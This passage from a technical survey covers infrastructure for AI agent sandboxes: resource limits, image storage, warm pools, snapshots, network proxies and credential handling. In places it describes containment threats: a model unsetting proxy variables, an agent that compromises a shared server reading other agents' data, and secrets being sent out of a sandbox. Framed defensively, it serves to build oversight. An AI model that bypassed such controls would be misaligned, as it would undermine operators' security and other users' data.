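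| Sandbox | Memory when idle or on average | Peak memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and its tools | About 185 MB early in the task | 197 MB to 4 GB, depending on the task | Zheng and colleagues |
| SWE-agent, one run | About 150 MB after a burst | 469 MB | Zhang and colleagues |
| Shell for coding tasks | 2 to 73 MB | 9 to 156 MB | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* |
| General-purpose container | About 50 MB | About 200 MB | *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* |
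| Web-search tools, shared by all requests | About 13 GB | About 13 GB | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* |
| Document retrieval, shared by all requests | Up to 98 GB | Up to 99 GB | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* |
| Linux desktop in a container | 0.6 GB | | Zhou and colleagues |
| Linux desktop in a virtual machine | 3.8 GB | | Zhou and colleagues |

The coding figures in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* are much lower than Zheng and colleagues' partly because the measured containers did not include the runtime. Moving the runtime out makes the sandbox smaller, but the runtime still uses memory outside it. The figures are also averages over whole benchmarks, two of which consist of short programming exercises, so they don't show how much the heaviest tasks need. Peaks were two to four times the average, compared with 15.4 times in the pydicom task.

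Retrieval and web search services each use one container that serves every request and keeps its search index or libraries loaded, so memory use hardly changes during a request. An operator can therefore set the guaranteed memory close to the peak without wasting much. Agents share this memory instead of each needing their own, although usage grew as more requests arrived at once.

An idle desktop in a virtual machine uses nearly as much memory as the heaviest of Zheng and colleagues' coding tasks did at its peak. For agents that use a desktop, changing the type of sandbox can save more memory than adjusting the limit. The container version used a sixth of the memory, and 13 models scored within 5 points of their results on the virtual machine version.

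The choice of framework can affect memory use as much as the task does. *AgentLens* compared its ten frameworks on the same 11 SWE-rebench tasks and found that the framework explained 53% of the variance in peak memory and the task only 4%. This is compatible with the twentyfold range between tasks that Zheng and colleagues found, because they used only one framework and ten times as many tasks. An operator who changes framework should therefore measure memory use again. SWE-agent's memory use had occasional sharp spikes, while that of another framework, CAMEL, rose in steps during the run, so a short trial would underestimate how much memory CAMEL needs.

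The studies also disagree on which resource runs out first. Zheng and colleagues concluded that it was memory. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* actually ran many requests at once, on a machine with 24 virtual processors and 216 GB of memory. The processors reached their limit first on SWE-bench, and the disk did on another coding benchmark.

In the same study, raising the total processor limit for all tool containers from two cores to eight made SWE-bench requests 1.88 times as fast. When the model took three times as long to respond, the speedup fell to 1.09 times because the tool calls overlapped less. Retrieval became 13 times as fast with the extra cores, while web search hardly changed.

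### How many agents fit on a host

Zheng and colleagues use their measurements to estimate how many agents a machine with 128 GB of memory and 24 cores can hold. Reserving 4 GB for each agent allows 32 agents, and reserving 2 GB allows 64. If all 64 are only waiting for the model, they need 185 MB each, or about 12 GB in total, which is less than a tenth of the machine's memory. At 13.2% of a core each, 64 agents use about 8.4 of the 24 cores.

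This calculation is based on single runs rather than a test with 64 agents, and it leaves no memory for the host. It still shows how large the gap is between what agents hold and what they occasionally need. According to Zheng and colleagues, demand is at its peak less than 2% of the time. If 64 agents peaked independently, on average only about one would be at its peak at any moment.

That figure depends on bursts being short. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that agents working on its longer challenges often start a full test suite, which can take well over 20 minutes, when a few targeted tests would do. An agent that does this could hold a large amount of memory for much longer than two seconds.

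### Limits at the average and at the peak

Suppose an operator sets the memory limit for the pydicom task at its average of 264 MB. The agent can read and edit files, but its first heavy test run needs up to 4,060 MB, and the kernel kills it. If the runtime is in the same container, the kill may also destroy the conversation with the model. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, memory peaked about 65% of the way through on average, so a kill at that point in a task of median length (8.1 minutes) would discard about five minutes of work. The replacement agent has to start a new container and may then hit the same limit when it runs the same test.

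A CPU limit set at an agent's average use can slow tasks enough to cause problems, even though it destroys nothing. A test that keeps one core busy for 5 seconds takes about 38 seconds when limited to 13.2% of a core, and may exceed its time limit. In most of the frameworks in *AgentLens*, tool calls typically kept at least one core busy while they ran.

Reserving the peak avoids both problems, but an agent that uses 264 MB on average leaves 93% of a 4,060 MB reservation idle. Agents that don't fit in the remaining memory have to wait. Zhang and colleagues submitted a batch of SWE-bench tasks over ten seconds to a virtual machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory. The batch took 105.6 minutes when every agent reserved its known peak for its whole run. It took 21.3 minutes with their system, which admits each action separately and can shut down idle sandboxes. Because the system changes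 more than the reservations, not all of the difference comes from reserving peaks.

A soft memory limit only partly solves the problem. When the kernel reclaims memory, it can't distinguish the agent's runtime from the test it has started, so it may slow down both. The same threshold also applies to commands that use very different amounts of memory, such as a Git query and a full test run. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose a controller that gives each tool call its own limit.

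Such a controller would benefit from knowing in advance what a command needs, but this can be predicted only roughly. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict memory use from the type of action and the history of the task. Its average error was 94 MiB, and it recognised only 83% of the actions that needed more than 1 GiB, so a hard limit would still be necessary.

The simplest alternative is to set the guaranteed share and the hard limit separately. Suppose an agent holds 200 MB between commands and its highest peak in unrestricted trial runs is 1.5 GB. A guaranteed share of 512 MB covers the time between commands and the lighter commands. A hard limit of 3 GB leaves room for a retry loop to add half a gigabyte and for the agent to try an approach that needs more memory than any in the trial runs. A 128 GB machine can fit 42 such agents if it reserves the hard limit for each, or 250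 if it reserves only the guaranteed share. The operator can choose a number in between, depending on how often the agents' memory use peaks at the same time.

The same agent might have a guaranteed quarter of a CPU core and a limit of two to four cores. The gap can be wide because a sandbox that doesn't get the extra cores just runs more slowly.

### When a limit changes the result

CPU and memory limits can also affect whether an agent solves a task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of processor time and memory for each task. Anthropic's scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's cluster used each recommended amount as both the guaranteed share and the hard limit,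 so a brief rise in memory use could kill the container. The leaderboard's sandbox provider tolerated such rises.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, runtime and tasks in six configurations, ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limits. Errors fell with each increase in resources.

| Resources allowed | Tasks with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
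|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the limits to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The success rate barely changed because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Between three times the recommended amount and no limit, errors fell by 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4. The avoided errors could explain less than half of that gain, even if each had become a success. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of memory.

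In one task, for example, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a standard set of Python data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that happen to use few resources over those that make good use of large tools, and a loose limit does the reverse.

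Other Claude models showed an effect in the same direction, though its size varied. Anthropic also tested SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Scores rose by only 1.54 points when it increased the available memory to five times the baseline, across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. The 6-point difference therefore applies only to Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the two extreme settings. Anthropic still advises scepticism about leaderboard differences under 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

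It advises benchmark designers to specify a guaranteed share and a hard limit for each task, far enough apart to prevent needless crashes but close enough that scores at the two values differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. An operator who wants agents to finish real work may choose differently, because the additional tasks completed without a limit would distort a benchmark but may be worth the memory in production.

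The benchmark's maintainers have since changed their settings. The notes to version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) identify eight tasks whose resources were too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Version 3.0 had the same problem on a larger scale. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the benchmark's reviewers, explains that some version 3.0 tasks failed because their resource limits were too low for the work, and that the team increased processor time, memory and running time across the benchmark.

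The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to choose the new limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose a reasonable setting that did not affect the final scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's account, ran the calibration experiments. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors come from models that refuse a task or exceed their output limit. The team also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, so the new limits may not account for the whole improvement.

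Every task in version 4.0 also has the same eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. A long time limit adds no cost when an agent finishes early, but it lets a stuck agent hold its memory for the full eight hours. Yuan and colleagues found that one model tried to edit files 2,757 times on a data-analysis benchmark and failed 95.4% of the time. One of its runs went through 786 rounds of tool calls. An operator can stop such a run much sooner by also limiting consecutive failures.

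## Preparing environments and starting them quickly

A Firecracker microVM can boot in about an eighth of a second, but an agent can't start work until the sandbox contains the right files. The host must first fetch the image, usually as compressed layers from a registry (a server that stores images). It then unpacks the layers onto its disk, joins them into one file system and starts the container or virtual machine. Many tasks need further set-up, such as adding the agent's tools, starting a database or loading large libraries into memory.

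In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed these steps for an image containing the Python libraries pandas, PyTorch and NLTK. With a 1 Gbit/s connection and nothing cached, the sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the layer with the three libraries took 15.0 seconds, and starting the container and importing the libraries took 2.1 seconds.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experience with the service that creates sandboxes for Amazon's agent training. For images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB, a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds to create when the host had to pull the image, and 4.1 seconds when the host already had it. In a check of 280 tasks, nine produced no result because their sandboxes weren't ready within two minutes.

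The delay grows when many sandboxes start together, because they compete for the same registry, network and disks. In one DeepSeek test, pulling full images held up container creation for the first 20 minutes.

### How much storage the images need

Software tasks need a lot of storage because each version of a repository may depend on different versions of other software. The figures below come from *SWE-smith* (2025) and *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), except for the last row, which comes from *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*.

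| Collection | Tasks | Images | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | One per task | 6 TB |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | One per task | 1.2 TB |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | One per task | 605 GB |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 125 | 290 GB |
| LLM-in-Sandbox | Any number | 1 | 1.1 GB |

These totals are only rough. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, yet its images average 1.2 GB, compared with 0.5 GB for the full set. The two sources probably differ in whether they measure compressed images or in how they count layers shared between images.

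SWE-smith creates its tasks by inserting many different bugs into the same version of a repository. It needs few images because all the tasks made from that version can share one. Real bugs come from different points in a project's history, so fewer of them can share an image.

LLM-in-Sandbox, the single-image system described earlier, has only Python and some scientific libraries in its image. The comparison with SWE-Gym's 6 TB is imperfect because most of LLM-in-Sandbox's tasks are questions about subjects such as mathematics, chemistry or long documents, which don't depend on an old version of a particular repository. Using a single image also means that nobody has prepared and tested the environment for each task. In one chemistry problem, the model first installed a chemistry library that failed to load because it conflicted with the installed version of NumPy. The model then installed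 Java and a different library, and got its first molecular structure on the eighteenth turn.

Installing packages in each sandbox can also give two attempts at the same task different versions, if a package's developers publish an update in between. In a test of 1,535 data-science scripts, Sivaraman and colleagues found that installing and importing the packages each script needed took 17 seconds on average, compared with about 5 seconds in a large image that already contained them.

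Yuan, Wu and colleagues store only what differs between tasks. All sandboxes share a few Python installations, and each task has an archive, typically about 100 MB, containing its repository and Python packages. This reduced the storage for SWE-bench Verified from 605 GB to 89 GB. In training runs with 128 sandboxes at a time, preparing an environment took about 24 seconds, compared with 89 seconds for a container. Unpacking many archives at once can overload the disk, so the system limits how many it unpacks in parallel.

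The method suits Python projects that need little other system software. When Yuan, Wu and colleagues applied it to SWE-smith, they kept only the roughly 20,000 tasks whose tests passed after a default installation. Each sandbox is also less isolated than a container, because it is a private directory tree on the host.

### Separate layers for the system, workspace and tools

DeepSeek's tasks are too varied for a small set of images. In one week in early 2026, its containers used 11,266 base images, which hold the operating system and general software. They also used 102,171 workspaces, each containing a task's repository and its dependencies. The microVMs used another 53,590 workspaces. The images in use that week took up more than 130 TB in total. The platform also had 103 toolkits, such as the program that runs the coding agent, and these changed often.

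Huang and colleagues store the base, the workspace and each toolkit as separate read-only layers, and the overlay file system stacks the requested layers when a container starts. Updating a toolkit then means rebuilding one layer. If each image combined all the parts, an update would mean rebuilding every image that contained the toolkit, possibly more than 100,000. The change to Docker took only 30 lines of code.

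A simpler way to keep the parts separate is to pack the workspace and toolkits into compressed archives and unpack them in each new sandbox. Huang and colleagues compared this with mounted layers, replaying a recorded sequence of tool calls instead of running a live model so that both versions did the same work. The tasks took 79 minutes with archives and 45 minutes with layers. A compressed archive must be unpacked from beginning to end, and every sandbox wrote its own copy of the files, so the archives caused about 5.5 times as much disk writing as the layers did.

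Mounting many layers slows container creation, so DeepSeek merges consecutive layers in advance, up to a limit of about 3 GB. Merging too much would duplicate files that several images could have shared. Updating layers independently can also put a new toolkit in a workspace where nobody has tested it.

Operators must also decide when a sandbox should receive an update. An image's tag is a name that can later point to a newer version, while its digest identifies one exact version. Amazon's cluster checks the registry whenever a request uses a tag, so security fixes take effect. Its training runs use digests, which guarantee that the agent and the tests that grade its work get the same image, but these runs don't receive a fix until someone changes the digest.

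### Loading files on demand

Layers avoid repeated unpacking, but the host still needs their contents. It can keep copies on its own disk, which works well when many sandboxes use the same images. An Amazon training run used only 24 to 88 images, and in one set of runs about 80% of repeat requests for an image came within ten seconds of the previous request. The training system in *InfiX-V1* (2026) relied on shared layers and local caches while creating over 100,000 sandboxes.

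Local copies help much less at DeepSeek. Within one job, half of the container images served three sandboxes or fewer, and half of the microVM images served only one. The servers in DeepSeek's tests had 3.4 to 5.8 TB of local storage, a small fraction of the 130 TB in use each week. Even if the downloads started earlier, the servers would still have to transfer, unpack and store the same data.

Programs never read most of that data. In sampled container images, they read between 4.2% (JavaScript) and 13.3% (Go) of the file data. The JavaScript images averaged 9.6 GB, so a sandbox that fetched a whole image would use only about 0.4 GB of it.

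With on-demand loading, the host first downloads only the image's metadata, which lists the files and where their contents are stored. It can then mount the image and start the container. When a program reads a file, the host fetches the contents it needs from shared storage. DeepSeek uses EROFS, a read-only file system that can decompress individual blocks without unpacking the whole image. Its shared storage handles large reads much better than small ones, so the host fetches neighbouring blocks together and keeps all the sandbox's writes on its local disk.

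Huang and colleagues tested this with a burst of 8,192 containers on ten servers, running a real evaluation workload.

| How the containers got their images | Time to finish all tasks | Data written to disk per server |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the server | About 35 minutes | About 600 GB |
| Loaded on demand | About 35 minutes | About 700 GB |
| Pulled in full from a registry | More than 60 minutes | More than 1,600 GB |

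On-demand loading was therefore about as fast as having every image in place beforehand. The times include the agents' work, so the difference in start-up time alone must be proportionally larger. The difference on other systems depends on the speed of the registry and shared storage.

DeepSeek had already built its shared storage for model training, and it is unusually fast. It has tens of servers, each with twenty 15 TB solid-state drives and two 400 Gbit/s network connections. A smaller operator may have nothing comparable. Sandboxes that load their images on demand also depend on the storage for as long as they run, so an outage can stall an agent halfway through a task. A sandbox with a fully downloaded image would keep working. Amazon decided against on-demand loading because it would have needed another component on every server.

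### Warm pools

A warm pool shortens the wait for a sandbox by creating sandboxes before anyone requests them, which is most useful when a person is waiting. The design-software company Figma uses warm pools for the agents in its products, and they reduced the delay in providing a sandbox by 90%, according to QCon AI's *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026), the abstract of a talk by the Figma engineer Pratik Agarwal. The abstract doesn't give the original delay or the size of the pools, so readers can't tell how much idle capacity the improvement required.

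An operator can estimate that capacity from the arrival rate r and the start-up time b. Each request takes one sandbox from the pool and triggers the creation of a replacement. On average, r × b replacements are being created at any moment. If requests arrive independently, the actual number varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(r × b). Allowing for three standard deviations gives:

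Pool size = r × b + 3 × √(r × b)

The pool size counts both the sandboxes that are ready and those still starting. The second term is the average number that are ready and idle. These account for the pool's extra resource use, since sandboxes created on request also use resources while they start.

In one set of training runs using Amazon's sandboxes, requests averaged 1.8 per second, and creating a sandbox from a cached image took about 4.1 seconds. At those rates, an average of 7.4 sandboxes are starting at once, and the pool needs 16 in total. About 8.6 of these are idle at any time, which adds up to 207 sandbox-hours a day. The pool saves 4.1 seconds on each of about 155,000 daily requests, a total of 177 hours. If every sandbox had to pull its image, starting one would take 17.4 seconds, about four times as long, and the pool would need 49 sandboxes. About 18 of them would be idle, roughly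 twice as many as with cached images.

However, the requests did not arrive independently, and 132 came in a single second when two training runs started together. Keeping 132 sandboxes ready for such a moment would use 3,168 sandbox-hours a day to save the same 177 hours of waiting. At Amazon's usual size of two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory each, the sandboxes would reserve 264 virtual processors and about 1 TiB of memory. The hosted service E2B charges $0.0504 an hour per virtual processor and $0.0162 an hour per GiB of memory, according to the developer blog LogRocket. At those prices, the idle sandboxes would cost about $730 a day, compared with $48 for the smaller pool.

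Using several images makes the pool less efficient again, because a warm sandbox can serve only requests for its own image. Keeping one sandbox ready for each of 88 images takes over five times the 16 sandboxes in the first calculation. Amazon's training typically makes eight attempts at each task, so a single ready sandbox may serve the first attempt and leave the other seven waiting. Keeping eight ready for every image would take 704 sandboxes and 5.5 TiB of memory.

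Yan and colleagues compared three pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair using a pool of warm sandboxes to test the agents' finished work. The pool reduced the typical wait for a test sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but the runs that used it reserved 2.46 times as many processor-hours for sandboxes. After the first step, training steps were on average 8.7 seconds shorter with the pool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer, so the experiment doesn't show a lasting speedup. Much of the wait for a sandbox didn't hold up training, which continued on other attempts in the meantime.

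The pool in that experiment kept unused sandboxes for 35 minutes. In simulations based on recorded runs, a limit of five minutes roughly halved the idle time, and the pool still served about 95% of requests immediately. A pool that is too small can be worse than none. In a later experiment, the team limited the pool to 32 sandboxes and created replacements at 0.3 per second. No sandbox was ready for about half of the requests, and those requests waited a median of 38.6 seconds. Amazon now creates sandboxes on request by default and leaves the pool as an option.

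A pool can also hold processes instead of whole sandboxes. For short GPU jobs, DeepSeek keeps Python processes ready with their libraries already loaded, inside containers that it reuses.

### Restoring from snapshots

A snapshot saves the result of setup without keeping a sandbox running. A disk snapshot preserves installed files, and a memory snapshot also preserves loaded libraries and running services. In Amazon's tests, Tencent's open-source system CubeSandbox restored a small microVM from a snapshot in 0.08 seconds, while Amazon's own system took 2.18 seconds to create a somewhat larger container.

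Larger snapshots take longer to restore. Sivaraman and colleagues restored 50 memory snapshots of different sizes in gVisor, and each took about 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 milliseconds per megabyte. A 100 MB snapshot therefore takes about 0.6 seconds and a 1,000 MB snapshot about 3.4 seconds. One snapshot containing every popular library would be slow to restore, and most scripts would use only a small part of it. A separate snapshot for each combination of libraries would restore quickly, but the scripts the researchers tested would have needed 1,308 of them, taking up 279 GB.

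The paper's system, Readie, uses a small number of shared snapshots. It estimates how long each of about 15,000 earlier scripts would take to start from each possible snapshot, including the time to load any missing libraries. It then repeatedly adds the snapshot that saves the most time overall, until it reaches a storage limit. The table shows the average time before a script could run, with a storage limit of 15 GB for every method.

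| Method | Average time until ready |
|---|---|
| Install packages for each script | 17.1 seconds |
| One large image | 4.9 seconds |
| One snapshot per combination, most of them stored remotely | 2.3 seconds |
| 33 shared snapshots | 0.8 seconds |

The snapshots are well chosen only if the earlier scripts are typical. On scripts from a separate source, the average time rose to 1.9 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 7 seconds. Agents also sometimes import new packages after their first turn, as they did in 31% of the sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined.

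Faster starts matter most for short tasks. In a replay of agents' code from three data-analysis benchmarks, Readie reduced start-up time by a factor of nine but total time only from 4.40 to 3.35 hours. Two of the benchmarks ran 1.2 times as fast, while the third, which has very short tasks, ran 13 times as fast. These totals exclude the model's generation time, so the speedup for a whole task would be smaller.

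Snapshots also become out of date. A memory snapshot works only with the file system on which Readie created it, so updating the base image requires recreating every snapshot. Loading libraries in advance can also change a program's behaviour. Some Python packages modify others when they load, and a script restored from such a snapshot gets the modified versions even if it doesn't import the packages that changed them. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving packages that modify others out of the snapshots.

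At DeepSeek, an agent can set up a sandbox interactively and save its changes in a disk snapshot as a new environment, which avoids the need for a separate system to build images. However, files left over from the set-up may include the answers to the task, so DeepSeek removes such files before saving and uses separate accounts for building environments and solving tasks.

Restoring a sandbox can be slower than creating one. In 2026, LogRocket timed five hosted services from the request until the first command had run. E2B took 0.72 seconds to create a sandbox and 0.66 to resume one. Vercel took 1.85 seconds to create one and 3.33 to resume one, and Daytona was also slower to resume. The services save and restore different things, so these times depend on more than snapshot speed.

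### Sharing one running environment

A platform can clean up a used environment instead of restoring a clean one for every task. Yan and colleagues tried this with sandboxes used to test agents' work. Resetting the repository with Git wasn't enough, because tests can also change installed packages, home directories and running processes. Their system records these at the start, restores them after each use and deletes the sandbox if restoration fails.

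The check took 0.23 to 0.51 seconds. Only 8 of 64,199 checks on SWE-bench Verified required a new sandbox, but 23.7% of those on SWE-Gym did, often because the tests had rebuilt parts of the project. Reuse reduced the number of sandboxes created per test by 29% compared with a warm pool that used each sandbox once. But the reused sandboxes still sat idle between tests, and creating sandboxes on request used the fewest sandbox-hours in simulations.

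Several agents can also share one environment. This is attractive for computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs through the screen. A copy of an online shop, for example, needs a web server and a database, which take time to start and use memory even when the agent is idle. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) runs these programs once and gives each agent only its own data, such as database changes, files and browser sessions. Every action carries an identifier that directs it to the right agent's data. To reset one agent's shop, the system pauses that agent's requests, waits for unfinished ones to complete and switches to a clean copy of the data while the server keeps running.

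The team compared this with separate Docker environments on WebArena, which uses copies of real web applications, and on OSWorld's Linux desktop. Eight environments ran at once.

| | WebArena, separate | WebArena, shared | OSWorld, separate | OSWorld, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 68.9 s | 25.7 s | 20.8 s | 5.8 s |
| Time for the whole batch | 69.2 s | 31.1 s | 27.5 s | 8.9 s |
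| Memory per environment | 2,103 MiB | 464 MiB | 2,654 MiB | 837 MiB |
| Extra storage per environment | 6,757 MiB | 13 MiB | 63 MiB | 29 MiB |

The paper's headline figures, including a 9.2-fold reduction in memory, come from a third benchmark, VisualWebArena, and are less reliable. The main text gives 1,745 MiB of memory for each separate environment, but the appendix gives 329 MiB for the same test. With the appendix's figures, the reduction would be only 1.7-fold.

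Most of the storage saving comes from keeping one common copy of the data and storing only each environment's changes to it. In another test with eight web environments, the team first did this while keeping the programs separate. Storage fell from 53 to 25 GiB, but the memory used by the web applications fell only from 15.2 to 13.6 GiB. Sharing the programs as well reduced that memory to 3.2 GiB and barely changed the storage. The agents and their browsers used about 7 GiB throughout, so the two changes together cut total memory by about half.

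Sharing the programs takes much more engineering. Developers have to find every database, file, cache and background job that an agent can change, and anything they miss could carry over from one agent to another. The system also has to wait for unfinished requests before switching to new data. In 100 stress tests, skipping that wait mixed old and new data every time, while the full procedure never did. In a test on one task, handling data outside the database added 0.8 seconds to preparation and 1.1 seconds to each reset. That task only read data, so the test doesn't show whether agents' changes stay private.

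Agents also scored higher with shared environments in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, in one case by 10 percentage points. If the shared and separate environments were equivalent, some of the differences should have favored the separate ones. Yan, Jiao and colleagues counted unresolved environment errors as failed tasks, so more frequent errors in the separate environments might explain part of the gap. Sharing also weakens isolation, because an agent that gained control of the shared web server could read or change the data of every other agent using it. Separate containers would greatly reduce that risk.

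## Providing network access and credentials inside the sandbox

An agent in a sandbox may need a network connection to install a package, fetch a private repository or call a company's test server, and many of these tasks also need a password or token. Unrestricted access would let the agent send any secret it can read to any site, so operators usually block all traffic by default and allow approved requests through a proxy, a server that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf.

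### How a request leaves the sandbox

Programs usually find the proxy through environment variables such as `HTTP_PROXY`. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, points out that the model can read and unset these variables, so the network must block every other route. In the paper's training system, a sandbox can reach only a tunnel back to the training program and a package proxy that requires authentication.

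The microVMs in *Tracekit Box* have no network card. A small forwarder inside each microVM accepts ordinary proxy requests and passes them to the host over vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. A proxy on the host checks the requested name against an allowlist, looks up its address, refuses private and internal addresses, and connects to the same address it checked. A request for an unlisted site waits up to two minutes for a person's approval.

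*Aegis OS* (2026) describes a similar path for a process sandbox, with a forwarder inside and a relay on the host. Because several agents share that host, each connection must carry a random token specific to its sandbox. Otherwise, one agent could use another's permissions.

Network rules can apply to addresses, domain names or individual requests. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) considers address rules insufficient for outside services, whose addresses change. DeepSeek's filters use addresses, but this works better for its own package mirrors because all copies of a mirror share one fixed address.

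A proxy that filters by domain name leaves the traffic encrypted, so it can't inspect what the agent sends to an approved site. To allow one part of a site and block the rest, the proxy has to decrypt each request, so programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), another paper on training agents, decrypts requests and can apply rules to paths and HTTP methods. Some programs accept only particular certificates and stop working when a proxy decrypts their traffic. GitHub's *Network Permissions* advises operators to turn on decryption only where they need rules for individual URLs.

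### Installing packages

Packages are easiest to install before the agent starts. In Codex's cloud version, setup scripts have full internet access, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows otherwise. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex can install dependencies automatically for projects using common package managers such as npm and pip, but more complex projects need a script. The training system in *LEGO-RL* (2026) includes the packages needed for testing in the image, so a network failure can't affect an agent's grade.

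An agent may still discover halfway through a task that it needs another package. Allowing one registry can take several entries. Python packages, for example, require both pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. A project that also needs system libraries requires access to an Ubuntu or Debian mirror. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that finding the right domains may take trial and error and offers a preset list, in which Willison counted 71 domains. GitHub lets users write `python` or `node` instead of naming each site. If a registry moves its files to a new domain, GitHub can update one shared list so that users don't have to edit every repository.

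A mirror, which is a local copy of a registry, reduces outside traffic and allows tighter network rules, but the operator has to keep it running. Huang and colleagues warn that an outage can make agents fail tasks, which corrupts training rewards and evaluation results. DeepSeek therefore runs several copies of each mirror, and if one fails, the network redirects its traffic to the others within seconds. A smaller operator can avoid this work by using the public registries through a proxy, but its agents will fail whenever a registry goes down.

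### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

The simplest way to give an agent a credential is to put it in an environment variable, where every command the agent runs can read it. At the healthcare company that Maiti describes, an audit found keys in shell start-up files, project folders and configuration files that any user could read. The company moved the keys into a separate container beside each agent. The agent now sends each request to a local address, and the second container adds the key and forwards the request. An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests this way, within limits on their rate, size and destination, but can't copy the keys.

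Codex's cloud version gives secrets only to the setup scripts and removes them before the agent starts. This works for a token used to download private packages, but not for credentials the agent needs to call a service while it works.

For that case, *Tracekit Box* gives the agent a placeholder instead of the real secret. The user ties each secret to particular sites and to one field of the request, normally the `Authorization` header. When the agent sends the placeholder to one of those sites in that field, the proxy replaces it with the real value. The proxy blocks the placeholder in any other traffic it can read. It also removes the real value from replies, in case a site repeats it.

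Such a proxy takes a lot of code. The one in Tracekit Box has about 4,600 lines, plus nearly as many lines of tests. Automated testing with malformed input found nine faults in Tracekit Box, six of them in the proxy, including one that could have sent a real credential to the wrong site. The developers fixed all nine. An organisation that writes its own proxy can expect to do similar work.

### A git push through the proxy

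Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine at Anthropic and keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside it. Suppose the agent has repaired a date parser and committed the change to a new branch. Anthropic's original account of the system and the current documentation, Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, together describe what happens next:

1. The agent runs `git push`. The Git program in the virtual machine has a limited credential that identifies it to Anthropic's proxy.
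2. Git sends the commits and this credential to the proxy, which runs outside the virtual machine.
3. The proxy verifies the credential and inspects the push. It rejects attempts to delete a branch or to push anything other than a branch, such as a tag.
4. The proxy replaces the limited credential with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the push.
5. GitHub applies the repository's own rules and accepts or rejects the change.

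Anthropic originally said the proxy also checked that a push went only to the configured branch. The current version does not limit which branches a push can update, and Anthropic tells users to set branch protection rules on GitHub instead. This moves some of the work from the proxy's operator to the owner of each repository.

An organisation that wanted to build the same path itself would need the following parts:

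| Component | What someone must build | What someone must monitor and update |
|---|---|---|
| Git settings in the sandbox | A connection to the proxy and a place for the limited credential | New versions of Git and other tools that use GitHub |
| Credential issuer | A limited credential for each session | Expiry and cancellation |
| Token store | Secure storage for the real GitHub tokens | Expired or withdrawn tokens, and who has access |
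| Proxy | Checks on each push, replacement of the credential | Outages, load, security fixes, changes to GitHub's interfaces |
| Session rules | A list of the repositories each session may use | New repositories and wrongly rejected requests |
| GitHub rules | Protection for important branches | Changes to branch names and to who may merge |

The proxy also has to support the other ways developers use GitHub. Anthropic's proxy rejects GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main programming interfaces, so common commands such as `gh pr` and `gh issue` fail. The agent has to use the other interface instead. A script that reads the GitHub token directly gets only a placeholder. Users can supply a real token, but anyone who uses the environment can then read it.

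With Tracekit Box, the agent's changes leave the sandbox as a patch instead of a push, and a person applies the patch to the project after the sandbox stops. The agent never needs permission to write to the repository, but someone has to apply the patch by hand for each task.

### Internal services

Many tasks depend on services that only the organisation can reach, such as a private package registry or a test database. GitHub lets administrators give its Copilot cloud agent access to a whole internal domain or to one path on it, such as a single project's packages.

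Adding a service to the allowlist doesn't help if the sandbox's network can't reach it. Anthropic's proxy can add stored keys to requests, but those requests come from Anthropic's network, so the service must accept connections from the internet. If the service is behind a company firewall, the company can run the sandboxes on its own machines. The stored keys aren't available there, so the company has to provide credentials another way.

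Podala Narasimha proposes keeping agents from connecting directly to sensitive systems. An agent that manages a Kubernetes cluster would send its requests to a gateway, and tool servers behind the gateway would hold the credentials and make the changes. This allows precise rules, such as permitting an agent to restart a program but not delete it. But someone has to write and maintain a tool server for each system, and the paper doesn't measure the overhead.

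Sometimes a local substitute for a remote service is enough. Claude Code's cloud machines come with the PostgreSQL and Redis databases installed, and the agent can start an empty one for its tests. If the tests need realistic data, someone still has to provide it.

### Containers inside the sandbox

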